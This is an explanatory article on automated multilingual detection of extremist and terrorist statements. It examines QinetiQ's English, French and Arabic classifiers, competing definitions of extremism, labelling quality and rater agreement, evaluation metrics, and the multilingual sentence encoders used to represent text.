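# Automated detection of extremist and terrorist statements in several languages

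## What the classifiers are asked to detect

Automated detection of extremist and terrorist statements means using computer programs to sort posts, speeches and quotations by how extreme their content is. The usual tool is a classifier, a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list. Researchers can train a classifier on examples labelled by hand. They can also use zero-shot prompting, which means giving a large language model a description of the labels but no examples. Because extremist material circulates in many languages, some researchers look for a method that works across several without new labelled examples for each.

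QinetiQ, a British defence company, trained classifiers in two linked studies to decide whether a single statement is ordinary, extremist or terrorist. Lane, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism*, used 839 English quotes from a public collection, in work that dates from 2021. Lane, State-Davey and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural Analytics*, extended the method to Arabic and, for debates about Brexit only, to French. QinetiQ calls ordinary statements "centrist", which here means moderate and does not refer to centre parties.

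The argument for automating detection is the volume of material. According to Lane and colleagues, intelligence staff currently identify possible threats by hand, from something a person has said or done, and only then monitor that person more closely. The people of interest are increasingly varied and publish through blogs, social media and video. An automatic first pass would let analysts cover more of this material and spend their time on the most worrying cases. The researchers had the same problem with their own data, as the House of Commons alone produced 310,396 speeches between 2015 and 2019, too many for them to label in full.

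### Statement, believer, attacker

"Detecting extremism" can mean finding a statement with extreme content, a person who holds extreme views, or a person who will commit violence. QinetiQ's classifier labels statements. The system around it is meant to estimate the probability that the author of a series of statements is, or is likely to become, involved in extremism or terrorism, and to alert an analyst when that probability passes a threshold.

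QinetiQ's own figures show that a statement's type often differs from its speaker's. In the English study, Lane and colleagues also sorted the speakers into the three types and counted what each type said. Of the quotes from people they classed as terrorists, 22% were centrist in content, 53% extremist and only 25% terrorist. People they classed as extremists made centrist statements more often than extremist ones, 58% against 41%. So even if a classifier labelled every statement correctly, an analyst who saw only one could still misjudge the speaker. An analyst could also mistake a historian who reads out a bomber's manifesto in a lecture for an extremist.

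Concluding that someone with extremist beliefs will become an attacker requires a further inference. Torregrosa, Bello-Orgaz and colleagues (2022), in *A survey on extremism analysis using natural language processing*, distinguish terrorism, which always involves violence, from extremism, which need not. Schmid (2013), in the research review *Radicalisation, De-Radicalisation, Counter-Radicalisation*, warned of the pitfalls of profiling people thought "likely" to become terrorists and noted that most findings came from small samples. A statement classifier's accuracy measures agreement with the people who labelled the statements, and doesn't show whether a person's words predict violence, which has to be tested separately.

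### Who counts as an extremist

Three raters, working separately, labelled each of QinetiQ's English quotes with the speaker's name removed. The published definitions were:

- **Centrist:** "someone with moderate views (general population)"
- **Extremist:** "someone with vocal opposition to fundamental values including democracy"
- **Terrorist:** "criminal with an ideological motive, including willingness to kill or harm civilians"

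All three definitions describe a kind of person, but the raters saw only anonymous passages. They had to imagine the speaker before choosing a label, which already blurred the distinction between a statement and the person who believes it. The same paper also gives a second wording, in which extremist views are those that "could incite violence" and a terrorist is someone willing to carry it out. The two wordings give different results even on easy cases. A peaceful argument for abolishing elections fits the first because it is vocal opposition to democracy, but it would be a stretch to call it incitement.

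QinetiQ's "extremist" label closely follows a British government definition that has since been replaced. In 2014 the official definition was the one in the 2011 Prevent Strategy, the government's programme for stopping people from being drawn into terrorism. Ministers developed it slightly in 2015. *Protecting UK charities from abuse for extremist purposes* (2024), a guide by the law firm Withers, quotes the 2015 version as "vocal or active opposition to our fundamental values, including democracy", followed by the rule of law, individual liberty and tolerance of different faiths. The UK government's *New definition of extremism (2024)* replaced it on 14 March 2024.

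Under the UK's 2024 definition, extremism is the promotion of an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance. The promoter must also aim to destroy other people's fundamental rights, to overturn the UK's liberal parliamentary democracy, or to create conditions that let others do so. The accompanying notes do not count holding any belief, lawfully campaigning for a change in the law, or seeking to alter the constitution by democratic means as extremism. They define "intolerance" as active repression, not strong dislike. Officials should look at intention first and, if it is unclear, look for a pattern, typically three or more instances in six months.

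Nobody can apply that test properly to one sentence. The government wrote it for departments deciding whom to meet and fund, with time to gather evidence about a group. QinetiQ's design does follow a person's statements over time, but its central classifier processes each one separately. The definition was still in force in spring 2026, when the UK government repeated it in *Protecting What Matters*, an action plan on social cohesion, and promised to embed it across government, saying the previous government had failed to do so. The official definition of terrorism has been much more stable. A paper from the ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, contrasts the workable definition in the Terrorism Act 2000 with a "policy spiral" over extremism since 2006.

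Scholars define extremism differently. J. M. Berger's book *Extremism* (2018) defines it as the belief that the success or survival of one's own group (the in-group) can never be separated from the need for hostile action against another (the out-group). Hostile action ranges from verbal attacks to genocide. Under this definition, demanding the arrest or deportation of all adherents of a religion is extremist, but disapproving of the religion because of its tenets is not. The definition does not mention democracy, so a speaker can reject elections without meeting it, and an elected government can meet it. Berger counts the Jim Crow laws, which enforced racial segregation in the United States, as extremist.

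*Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026) reproduces an adapted version of terrorism scholar Alex Schmid's definition of extremism as political expression that the moderate mainstream does not accept, typically from people who are anti-democratic, intolerant, uncompromising and ready to let the end justify the means, including violence. Schmid separates extremists from radicals, who may also stand far from the mainstream but keep an open mind, and holds that both terms make sense only relative to the mainstream thinking of a given period. This is a problem for a classifier, because its training data are fixed in one period. The definition also fits segregation laws badly, because they had mainstream support in their time and place. In *Violent and Non-Violent Extremism*, Schmid (2014) rejects the distinction between violent and non-violent extremists as invalid and offers twenty indicators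 for monitoring extremist statements and actions.

This invented, fairly mild statement shows how the definitions differ: "Elections have had their day. A council of engineers should govern in place of Parliament." A plain reading of each definition gives these results.

| Definition | Extremist? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QinetiQ's label, in Lane and colleagues | Yes | It is vocal opposition to democracy |
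| QinetiQ's second wording | No | Nothing in it is likely to incite violence |
| UK policy, 2015 to 2024 | Yes | It opposes a listed fundamental value |
| UK policy since 2024 | No, on this evidence | The speaker wants to replace parliamentary democracy, but shows no ideology of violence, hatred or intolerance |
| Berger | No | There is no out-group |
| Schmid | Unclear | It is anti-democratic and outside the mainstream, with no sign of a closed mind or of support for violence |

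A classifier that reproduced QinetiQ's labels perfectly would therefore flag a speaker whom current British policy does not cover. It could also miss Berger's deportation example, which is plainly extremist by Berger's definition. Under QinetiQ's definition, the label depends on whether a rater counts religious freedom among the "fundamental values", and the published wording names only one of these, democracy.

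The choice of definition affects which texts a model identifies as extremist. When Nikolaev and Mattheis gave language models the UK, Berger and Schmid definitions in turn, the models picked out overlapping but different sets of texts. (Their paper dates the UK definition to 2014 but uses the 2024 text.) They also told the models to judge only the content of a document and ignore its source or author, which is a sensible rule for sorting text but close to the opposite of what the 2024 guidance requires of officials. Torregrosa and colleagues found no academic consensus on a definition, so every accuracy figure in this field is relative to the definition chosen.

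### How a classifier learns, and how to score it

A classifier learns from statements that raters have labelled, not from the definition itself. Another program first turns each statement into a list of numbers, which places it as a point in a space where texts of similar meaning lie close together. Training adjusts a boundary until, as far as possible, the points labelled extremist fall on one side and those labelled centrist on the other. A new statement gets the label of the side it falls on. The definition affects the classifier only through the raters' choices, and anything else that correlates with those choices affects it too. If most of the extremist examples mention a particular war, mentioning that war will push a new statement towards the extremist side, whatever its author thinks of the war.

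Researchers hold back some labelled statements during training and compare the classifier's answers on them with the raters'. The standard measures can all be calculated from the confusion matrix, a table of true labels against predicted ones. Raters labelled 681 of QinetiQ's 839 English quotes centrist, 130 extremist and 28 terrorist, which gives 158 extreme quotes when the last two groups are combined. Suppose, for illustration, that a program flags 200 of the 839 quotes as extreme and is right about 120 of them.

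- **Recall** is the share of truly extreme statements that the classifier catches: 120 of 158, or 76%.
- **False positive rate** is the share of harmless statements that it flags: 80 of 681, or 12%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged statements that are truly extreme: 120 of 200, or 60%.

Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated from one kind of statement, so they do not depend on how many there are of the other kind, but precision does. If the same program were run on a collection with the same 158 extreme quotes and ten times as many centrist ones, it would flag 800 harmless quotes alongside the 120 extreme ones. Precision would fall to 13%, although the program had not got any worse.

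Many classifiers return a probability, and the user chooses the threshold above which a statement is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off over all thresholds. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number, the chance that a randomly chosen extreme statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. Some studies instead report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class.

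Plain accuracy, the share of all statements labelled correctly, is the most familiar measure, but it is misleading on data like these because most of the quotes are centrist. A program that labels every quote "centrist" gets 681 of the 839 right, an accuracy of 81%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of each class labelled correctly. The same program gets 100% of the centrist quotes right, 0% of the extremist and 0% of the terrorist, which averages to 33%, the same as picking labels at random. By coincidence, Lane and colleagues also report detecting extremism "81% of the time", but that figure is recall on the extremist quotes, where this program scores 0%.

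Lane and colleagues calculate balanced accuracy by multiplying the correct decisions in each class by a weight, which is the total number of quotes divided by the number of classes times the size of that class. The weight is 839 / (3 × 681), about 0.4, for a centrist quote and 839 / (3 × 28), about 10, for a terrorist quote. This is the right choice when the rare class is the one that matters, but the 28 terrorist quotes then account for a third of the score, so labelling just one of them differently changes the three-way balanced accuracy by more than a percentage point.

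## Collecting and labelling the quotes

All the English quotes come from Wikiquote, a website where volunteers collect sourced quotations, including the 28 terrorist quotes that weigh so heavily in QinetiQ's balanced accuracy. Lane and colleagues were looking for existing material that they could freely reuse. They also wanted dated quotes spread over a substantial part of each speaker's life, because the finished system would follow people over time. From the roughly 35,000 people on Wikiquote's English pages, the team picked 48, who supplied 839 quotes.

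### The people in the English set

The 48 people come from four groups:

- Islamist and far-right terrorists
- Islamist and far-right extremists
- UK and EU politicians
- Islamic campaigners against violence

The politicians stand in for the general population. Lane and colleagues reasoned that politicians sometimes talk about terrorism without being involved in it, but mostly talk about other things. If only the Islamists in the dataset talked about Islam, a classifier could learn to flag ordinary Muslims for their religious vocabulary. Including campaigners, who use much of the same vocabulary to argue against violence, should reduce this risk by weakening the link between the topic and the label.

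It did not remove the link altogether, since religious terms still appeared in the team's list of words most typical of the extremist label, next to swear words and references to American politics. There is no matching safeguard for the far right, because the team added no group of people who speak bluntly about immigration or national identity without being extremists, apart from any politicians who do.

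Politicians are also a doubtful substitute for the general population. The words most typical of the centrist quotes mainly concerned British politics, which most people don't post about, and people who swear online are not usually extremists. Lane and colleagues ran into a similar problem in their 2023 study. When they fitted a two-dimensional map of attitudes to Brexit on Wikiquote quotes and applied it to speeches in the House of Commons, attitudes that had formed separate clusters overlapped heavily. They attributed this to the peculiar language of parliamentary debate and concluded that the training data must suit the target application. By that standard, quotes from politicians are poor training data for screening social media.

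Nearly all of the 158 extreme quotes come from nine people, one of whom is Osama bin Laden. Lane and colleagues classed 81.3% of the 48 speakers as centrist, 8.3% as extremist and 10.4% as terrorist, which works out at 39, 4 and 5 people. The centrist speakers made no terrorist statements, and fewer than 1% of their quotes were extremist. A classifier trained on the extreme quotes may partly learn how those nine people talk, which affects how to interpret its test scores.

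Extracting the quotes from Wikiquote took some work because contributors enter them as free text. A page usually has one bullet point per quote, with the source and date underneath, but the site doesn't enforce this format. The team wrote a tool that recorded each quote with its speaker, date and source, and added rules to recognise dates in many formats. When a date was missing, they checked the citation or searched the internet, then corrected Wikiquote. When a date was vague, such as a year on its own, they used the earliest possible date, so a quote can appear up to a year too early in a speaker's timeline. This doesn't affect a classifier that treats each quote separately, but it could matter for tracking a person over time.

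### Three raters and no agreement score

The three raters, a woman and two men, came from the same team. They received the quotes in random order and without the speakers' names, so that they could not simply label the speaker, although a rater might still recognise a famous passage. Lane and colleagues combined the three ratings into a single label but do not explain how. A majority vote would not settle every case, because there were three possible labels and each rater could choose a different one.

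The study also does not report how often the raters agreed. This is a serious gap because their labels are its only standard of correctness. If raters who share an office and a set of definitions often disagree about whether a quote is extremist, a classifier that matches the combined label 81% of the time may be about as good as the labels allow. If they nearly always agree, the classifier has a lot of room for improvement.

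The usual measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to three or more raters. The correction for chance is large when one label dominates. Two people who labelled QinetiQ's quotes at random, each using the three labels in the proportions of the final set, would still agree on 68% of the quotes, because both would choose "centrist" most of the time. Two raters who agreed on 75% of the quotes would therefore have a kappa of only 0.21, and 90% agreement would give 0.68.

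Many researchers still interpret kappa scores using Landis and Koch's scale, as in *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026). On this scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when the category being labelled is rare. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators deciding whether posts were scams agreed more than 97% of the time, yet the average kappa across languages was 0.25. The same project's annotators reached 0.50 when they sorted posts into hateful, offensive and neutral, a task closer to QinetiQ's. A moderate score for the English quotes would therefore have been acceptable.

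### The French quotes are about Brexit

The 2023 study added many more quotes, 6,254 in all, but only about half of them are labelled for extremism. The others are labelled for the speaker's attitude to Brexit. Lane and colleagues chose Brexit because British MPs' votes on it are public, which let the researchers compare what MPs said with how they voted.

All of the French data belongs to the Brexit half. The team started from 409,415 quotes by 577 deputies in the National Assembly, the lower house of the French parliament, from June 2017 to December 2019. They kept the 4,231 that contained French keywords for Brexit and translated them with AWS Translate, Amazon's machine translation service. To find the relevant quotes, they used active learning. A program learns from the existing labels and picks out the unlabelled items most likely to be relevant. A person labels those, and the program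 learns again. This saves a lot of reading when relevant items are rare.

One person judged 1,267 French quotes in this way and found that 1,132 were not about Brexit. Three raters sorted the other 135 into 75 against Brexit, 45 neutral, 15 in favour of a soft Brexit and none in favour of a hard Brexit. Nobody labelled any French quotes as centrist, extremist or terrorist, so QinetiQ has not tested its method on extremism in French. The French results can show only whether the method sorts attitudes to one political question in one parliament, using very few examples.

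### The Arabic quotes

The Arabic set has the three extremism labels. Lane and colleagues combined four sources because they could not find a single large source of dated Arabic quotes by named people on relevant subjects.

| Source | Quotes | Who labelled them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight Arabic and Western news websites, searched by hand | 63 | Three raters |
| BBC News Arabic and Al Jazeera, searched with a semi-automatic tool | 149 | Three raters |
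| Jihadology, an academic archive of jihadist documents | 107 | Three raters |
| Iraqi parliament, September 2020 to March 2021 | 1,995 | One rater, with active learning |

Searching by hand was slow and required someone who knew Arabic. The semi-automatic tool looked for quotation marks in news articles and showed the user each quote with its context and an English translation, so someone who didn't know Arabic could use it. The Jihadology quotes all come from one section of the archive, which collects reactions to the death of Osama bin Laden in 2011. Much of the rest of the archive was in a protected PDF format that the team could not easily process.

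The raters read AWS translations, while most of the classification experiments used the original Arabic. The labels therefore record how English speakers read a machine translation. If the translation lost a religious allusion or made a figure of speech sound like a threat, the error carried over into the label, and the classifier was trained to reproduce it. Lane and colleagues don't report an agreement score for these ratings either, or any check of the labels by Arabic speakers.

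There were too many parliamentary quotes to label individually, so the team returned to active learning. One rater marked translated quotes as extreme or not, while the program repeatedly selected those it predicted were most likely to be extreme. After labelling 1,005 quotes from all the Arabic sources, the rater had found no extreme quotes from the parliament. The team concluded that there were none and labelled all 1,995 parliamentary quotes centrist.

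That conclusion is plausible but goes further than the evidence. Even if all 1,005 quotes had come from the parliament, 990 parliamentary quotes would have been labelled unread. The program put the likeliest candidates first, which makes the conclusion more credible, but it could only look for extremism similar to the examples it was trained on. Since the parliament supplied no extreme examples, these must have come from elsewhere. If they were mostly jihadist statements, a deputy's call, in dry legal language, to strip a minority of its rights might never have reached the rater, even though J. M. Berger's definition would cover it.

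The finished set has 2,314 quotes, of which 2,176 are centrist, 117 extremist and 21 terrorist. All 138 extreme quotes come from the three small sources, where they make up 43% of the quotes, and 92% of the centrist quotes come from one parliament. A classifier could therefore score well just by recognising parliamentary speech, which may inflate the Arabic scores.

### COUNTER: the same posts, different labels

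Despite these weaknesses, labelling each statement by hand was better than much of the earlier practice. Gaikwad, Ahirrao and colleagues reviewed the field in *Multi-Ideology, Multiclass Online Extremism Dataset, and Its Evaluation Using Machine Learning* (2023) and found that most collections covered one ideology, used yes-or-no labels and had little checking. One team labelled Kazakh posts as extremist if they contained chosen keywords, so a classifier trained on those labels can only learn the keyword list. Another team gathered 19,497 Facebook posts and had the public check the labels on 25 of them.

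A better comparison for QinetiQ's data is COUNTER, a dataset from the French research institute Inria that covers the same three languages. *Beyond Dataset Creation* (Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2024) describes 2,650 posts in English, 2,650 in French and 2,499 in Arabic. A contractor collected them by keyword from Facebook, Twitter, Telegram, Reddit and 4chan, and they date from 2015 to 2023. Most of the writers are anonymous, and the posts are much closer to what a monitoring system would process than quotations from famous people are. The English and French posts are mainly far-right and the Arabic ones mainly jihadist, so language and ideology are hard to separate here too.

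COUNTER grades each post on two scales. "Radicalization Level" has six steps: neutral, expressing radical views, using radical propaganda, association with radical groups, dehumanising others, and calling for action against others. These steps mix facts about the writer, such as association with a group, with features of the text, such as dehumanising others, and one post can easily show both. "Call for Action" has five steps, from "negative" to "very high". Riabi and colleagues define it by how strongly a post motivates specific actions. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) reuses the scale but describes it as measuring whether a post needs intervention, up to urgent action. A post urging readers to attend a rally tomorrow could score high under the first definition and low under the second.

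The contractor also produced the original labels, following fixed guidelines meant to keep out personal judgement. The researchers knew little about how this labelling went, so they had two trained linguists relabel the French posts and 921 of the English ones. Both are native French speakers fluent in English. One is a practising Muslim of North African background, and the other is a European Catholic with left-wing views. The researchers gave them loose instructions to see how much people's own readings differ.

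The readings differed a great deal. The table gives Cohen's kappa for each pair and Fleiss' kappa for all three.

| | French, radicalization level | French, call for action | English, radicalization level | English, call for action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two linguists | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Younger linguist and contractor | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Older linguist and contractor | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
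| All three | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

The French scores are moderate on the Landis and Koch scale, but the English ones are not far above chance. Some of the disagreement comes from the design, since the instructions were loose and the linguists were reading English as a second language. They also remarked that the English posts were far cruder and more violent than the French ones, which made it hard to apply one scale to both. Reading in a second language cannot be the whole explanation, because the same two linguists agreed more on English posts generated by a language model. Their kappa rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for radicalization level and from 0.17 to 0.40 for call for action, which may be because generated posts are easier to interpret than real ones.

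Nobody labelled the Arabic posts a second time, and neither project has published an agreement score for Arabic. Arabic is the only language besides English in which QinetiQ tested its method on extremism.

### What disagreement does to a classifier

Riabi and colleagues also measured how much a classifier's score depends on the choice of labels. They used the call-for-action scale and the French posts, for which they had three sets of labels. A model trained on the contractor's labels reached a macro-F1 of 65.7 out of 100 when tested against the contractor's labels. On the same posts, the model scored 52.6 against the majority vote of all three annotators and 50.3 against labels combined by MACE, a statistical method that gives more weight to annotators it estimates to be reliable.

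The drop is all the more striking because the contractor was one of the three annotators behind the combined labels, so the two sets overlap. Models trained on the combined labels also did worse when tested on the contractor's labels, scoring about 53, compared with 57 or 58 on the combined labels.

The contractor's labels gave the highest score, but that does not make them the most accurate. Consistent labels are easier to learn, even when they are wrong, and Riabi and colleagues suggest that the contractor read the posts more uniformly and possibly more strictly. They also trained a model on every annotator's label as a separate example, without settling on one label per post. It scored between 56 and 57 on all three versions of the test, well below the best score, but its score hardly varied with whose judgement the test used.

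QinetiQ used the same three people's labels for training and testing, so its published scores are of the same kind as the 65.7 here. How far they would fall against another team's labels is unknown. The drop could well be smaller than in COUNTER, since raters have less room to disagree over three broad labels than over five or six fine ones. But raters from one team may share assumptions that outsiders would not.

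Specialists who answer a narrow question can agree much better. de Kock and colleagues asked doctoral researchers who study the incel forum Incels and the white supremacist forum Stormfront whether particular words were insider language. In trial rounds of 50 words for each forum, the researchers' answers agreed with an author's, with kappas of 0.76 and 0.79. Expertise also matters for labelling whole posts, because much of the vocabulary is unfamiliar to outsiders. In incel slang, "going ER" means committing a mass murder like Elliot Rodger's, and a rater who did not know this could easily label a threat as harmless.

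### Newer datasets

The collections released since COUNTER do not fill the gap in multilingual data. de Kock and colleagues released 19.4 million forum posts, but 95% of those from Stormfront and 87% of those from Incels are in English, and the posts have no extremism labels. *FASCIST-O-METER* (2025) uses English-language Stormfront posts and a leaked database from Iron March, a neo-fascist forum.

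Work in other languages tends to cover one language at a time, and the target differs in each. In *ALERT*, Rashid, Piyas and colleagues (2025) collected religiously aggressive texts in Bengali. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) is an entry to a German competition on harmful posts, whose labels include calls to action, meaning calls for any specific behaviour, not only violence. *Detection of offensive content in the Kazakh language* has separate labels for religious extremism (2,110 texts) and national extremism (2,076). Only 16% of its 10,190 texts are neutral, far less than a monitoring system would meet in practice.

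*Mute Cods* (Laken, Marino and colleagues, 2026) presents the most multilingual of the new datasets. The dataset consists of Telegram messages that domain experts labelled for hate speech and for conspiracy theories, including the claim that elites are deliberately replacing the native population. Agreement between the experts was again only moderate. Someone can believe in a replacement plot without wanting violence, so these labels cannot substitute for QinetiQ's.

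## Turning statements in any language into vectors

The classifier learns from vectors, lists of numbers that represent the quotes. The method that produces these vectors determines which quotes the classifier treats as similar and whether it can relate an Arabic quote to an English one.

### Counting words

The oldest method gives each word in the vocabulary its own position in the list. A "one-hot" vector represents a single word, with a 1 in that word's position and 0 everywhere else. Adding the one-hot vectors of all the words in a quote gives its word counts. Counting n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, keeps some of the word order. Lane and colleagues used single words and pairs as the baseline for their English study. After removing function words such as "the" and "at", they had 7,178 distinct words and 6,426 distinct pairs, far more features than the 839 quotes a classifier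 could learn from.

Raw counts give the most weight to words that are common everywhere. The usual correction is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). In its textbook form, it multiplies a word's count in a document by log(N / n), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. Lane and colleagues used TF-IDF to find the words most typical of each label, treating all the quotes with one label as a single document. With three documents, a word that appears under every label gets a weight of log(3/3) = 0, however often it occurs.

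TF-IDF changes the weights, but every word still has a separate position, so the vectors contain nothing about meaning. Consider three invented statements:

- A: "Join the armed struggle."
- B: "Take up arms with us."
- C: "The library opens at nine."

A and B make the same appeal but share no words, while A and C share only "the". A program that keeps function words will therefore rate A, a call to arms, as closer to C, a library's opening hours, than to B. Translations have the same problem. "Attack" and the French "attaque" have different positions in the vector, so a classifier trained on English word counts could use only the few French words with identical spelling, such as "Brexit". It could use almost nothing in Arabic, which has a different alphabet.

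### Vectors that reflect meaning

Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Word2vec, a method from 2013, relies on this. It trains a small neural network to guess a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word, and uses the network's internal weights for each word as that word's vector. "Bomb" and "explosive" appear in many of the same contexts, so they end up with similar vectors. Vector arithmetic can also capture some relationships between words. For example, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lies close to the vector for "queen".

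Words with opposite meanings, such as "support" and "oppose", can have similar vectors because they fit into the same sentences. This makes it harder to tell a supporter of violence from a campaigner against it. Word2vec also gives each word a single vector, so "cell" has the same vector in "prison cell" and "terrorist cell". Later language models, such as Google's BERT, give a word a different vector in each sentence.

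Programs usually compare two vectors u and v by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in u and v, and |u| is the length of u. Suppose a program placed statement A at (0.6, 0.8), B at (0.8, 0.6) and C at (0.8, −0.6). All three vectors have length 1, so the denominator is 1. A and B have a similarity of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. A and C have a similarity of 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so their vectors are at right angles.

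### One vector for a whole statement

QinetiQ needed vectors for passages, and averaging the word vectors would discard the word order. It chose Google's Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which turns a passage into 512 numbers. Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Sentence Encoder*, offered two designs:

- **Transformer:** The program adjusts each word's vector according to all the other words in the sentence and their order. It then adds up the adjusted vectors and divides by the square root of the sentence's length.
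- **Deep averaging network:** The program averages the vectors of single words and word pairs, then passes the average through further layers. It keeps word order only within pairs.

The transformer is usually more accurate than the averaging network, but its computing time grows with the square of the sentence's length, whereas the network's grows in proportion to length. Cer and colleagues trained both models on several tasks at once, using Wikipedia, web news, question-and-answer pages, discussion forums and sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other.

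The encoder helps a small project because it has learned a good deal about language before anyone labels a quote. Cer and colleagues tested this on the sentiment of film reviews. With 1,000 labelled examples, a classifier that used the transformer's vectors was right 84.9% of the time, almost as often as with all 67,349 examples (85.4%). Networks with no earlier training reached 67% to 68% with 1,000 examples. But QinetiQ had only 28 terrorist quotes, its rarest class, so this result doesn't show that it had enough of them.

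None of the 512 numbers stands for violence, religion or any other concept on its own. Rotating the whole space would change the numbers but not the cosine similarities between vectors, which are what matters. Each vector reflects topic, tone and style together, and the classifier has to find a boundary that separates the mixture the raters called extremist from the rest. Lane and colleagues treat each vector as a noisy measurement of the speaker's state of mind, but the encoder was trained only on text, not on data about anyone's state of mind.

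*Multilingual Universal Sentence Encoder for Semantic Retrieval*, by the encoder's developers Yang, Cer and colleagues (2019), reports that the multilingual version of USE cuts inputs off after 100 tokens in its transformer version and 256 in a faster version. Lane and colleagues, however, describe it as converting passages of any length. A token is a word or a piece of one, so a 100-word quote can exceed the lower limit, and the encoder would then ignore the end of it.

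QinetiQ also chose USE because Cer and colleagues had found less social bias in it than in GloVe, an older set of word vectors. Their tests measured how strongly the vectors associated groups of names with pleasant or unpleasant words, among other pairings. In USE, the link between male names and careers almost vanished, with an effect size of 0.02 against 1.81 for GloVe. The preference for young people's names over old people's barely changed (1.01 against 1.21), and two of the three tests that compared European American and African American names still showed a statistically significant preference for European American names. The tests covered the averaging network in English and did not include religion, so they can't show whether USE places ordinary Muslim vocabulary too close to talk of violence, which is the bias that matters most here.

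### Putting languages into one space

Encoders trained separately on English and Arabic would produce unrelated vectors, so a classification boundary learned from one set would not work on the other. A multilingual encoder needs a vocabulary that covers every target language and training that places a sentence close to its translation.

Yang and colleagues split text into word pieces, using a vocabulary of 128,000 pieces chosen from 8 million sentences balanced across 16 languages, including English, French and Arabic. A vocabulary that covers a language poorly can lose much of its text. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding*, found that an earlier multilingual vocabulary turned 71% of Sinhala tokens into an "unknown" symbol. Their own encoder, LaBSE, uses about 501,000 pieces for 109 languages.

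To align the languages, both teams used translation ranking. The program takes a batch of N sentence pairs, each a sentence x and its translation y. For every x, it has to pick the right y from all N candidates. Feng and colleagues give the basic quantity that training makes as small as possible:

loss = −(1/N) × Σᵢ log [ exp(xᵢ · yᵢ) / Σₙ exp(xᵢ · yₙ) ]

The fraction is the probability that the program assigns to the right translation. Suppose that statement A is at (0.6, 0.8), as before, its Arabic translation is at (0.8, 0.6), and the Arabic version of the library sentence is at (0.8, −0.6). The probability is e^0.96 / (e^0.96 + e^0), or 72%, which adds −log 0.72 = 0.32 to the sum. If the wrong sentence were as close as the right one, the probability would be 50% and the term 0.69. Reducing the loss therefore moves translations closer together and other sentences further away. LaBSE's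 batches contain 4,096 pairs, so the program compares each true translation with 4,095 wrong ones. Its training data include 6 billion translation pairs.

Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *Making Monolingual Sentence Embeddings Multilingual using Knowledge Distillation*, took a different route. They started with a good English encoder, the "teacher", and trained a multilingual "student" to copy it. For each English sentence s and its translation t, training minimises

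|teacher(s) − student(s)|² + |teacher(s) − student(t)|²

so the student must place both sentences where the teacher places the English one. In the example above, if the student copied the teacher exactly on statement A but put the Arabic translation at (0.8, 0.6), the loss would be 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, and training would move the Arabic vector towards (0.6, 0.8).

Training a language model on text in many languages is not enough to make its sentence vectors comparable across languages. Reimers and Gurevych took XLM-RoBERTa, whose training text covers 100 languages, and trained it to judge sentence similarity in English only. Its similarity scores for English–Arabic pairs had a rank correlation of only 0.44 with people's ratings. With teacher-student training on translations, the correlation was 0.78.

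The two methods have different strengths. The table gives Reimers and Gurevych's results. The scores are correlations with human similarity ratings, multiplied by 100, except in the last column, which gives F1 for finding exact translations among a large number of sentences.

| Encoder | Arabic–Arabic | English–Arabic | English–French | Finding French–English translations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
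| Multilingual USE | 76.4 | 79.3 | 82.6 | 86.3 |
| LaBSE | 69.1 | 74.5 | 77.0 | 92.5 |
| Best teacher-student model | 79.6 | 82.3 | 84.9 | 87.1 |

LaBSE is best at recognising exact translations and worst at rating sentences that mean roughly the same thing. Detecting extremism requires matching sentences with similar meanings, because two recruiters rarely use translations of the same sentence. On this evidence, QinetiQ's choice of multilingual USE was sensible for its time.

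Both methods depend on translated text. Reimers and Gurevych used United Nations documents, film and TED talk subtitles, news commentary and religious magazines, among other sources, but no forum posts. Such collections probably lack much of the coded language of extremist forums. The student model also inherits the teacher's measure of sentence similarity, which was learned from English. Similarly, Yang and colleagues filled gaps in multilingual USE's training data by machine-translating English material into the other languages.

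### Encoders in use in 2025 and 2026

*On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) divides current multilingual encoders into two families. One builds on models such as XLM-RoBERTa, which read a whole text at once. The other adapts large language models originally built to generate text. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) tests multilingual encoders including Jina v5, F2LLM-v2, Harrier, Qwen3-Embedding, Multilingual E5 and BGE-M3.

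EmbeddingGemma 2, which Google released in October 2026, is still trained using the two ideas from 2019 and 2020. In *EmbeddingGemma 2*, Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026) describe training it first to copy the vectors of a larger teacher, Gemini Embedding 2, with a ranking loss playing a bigger part later. It turns text, images, audio and video into 768 numbers, and its text part has 271 million parameters, small enough for cheap hardware. The model was trained on inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, so it could take in whole speeches that multilingual USE would cut off.

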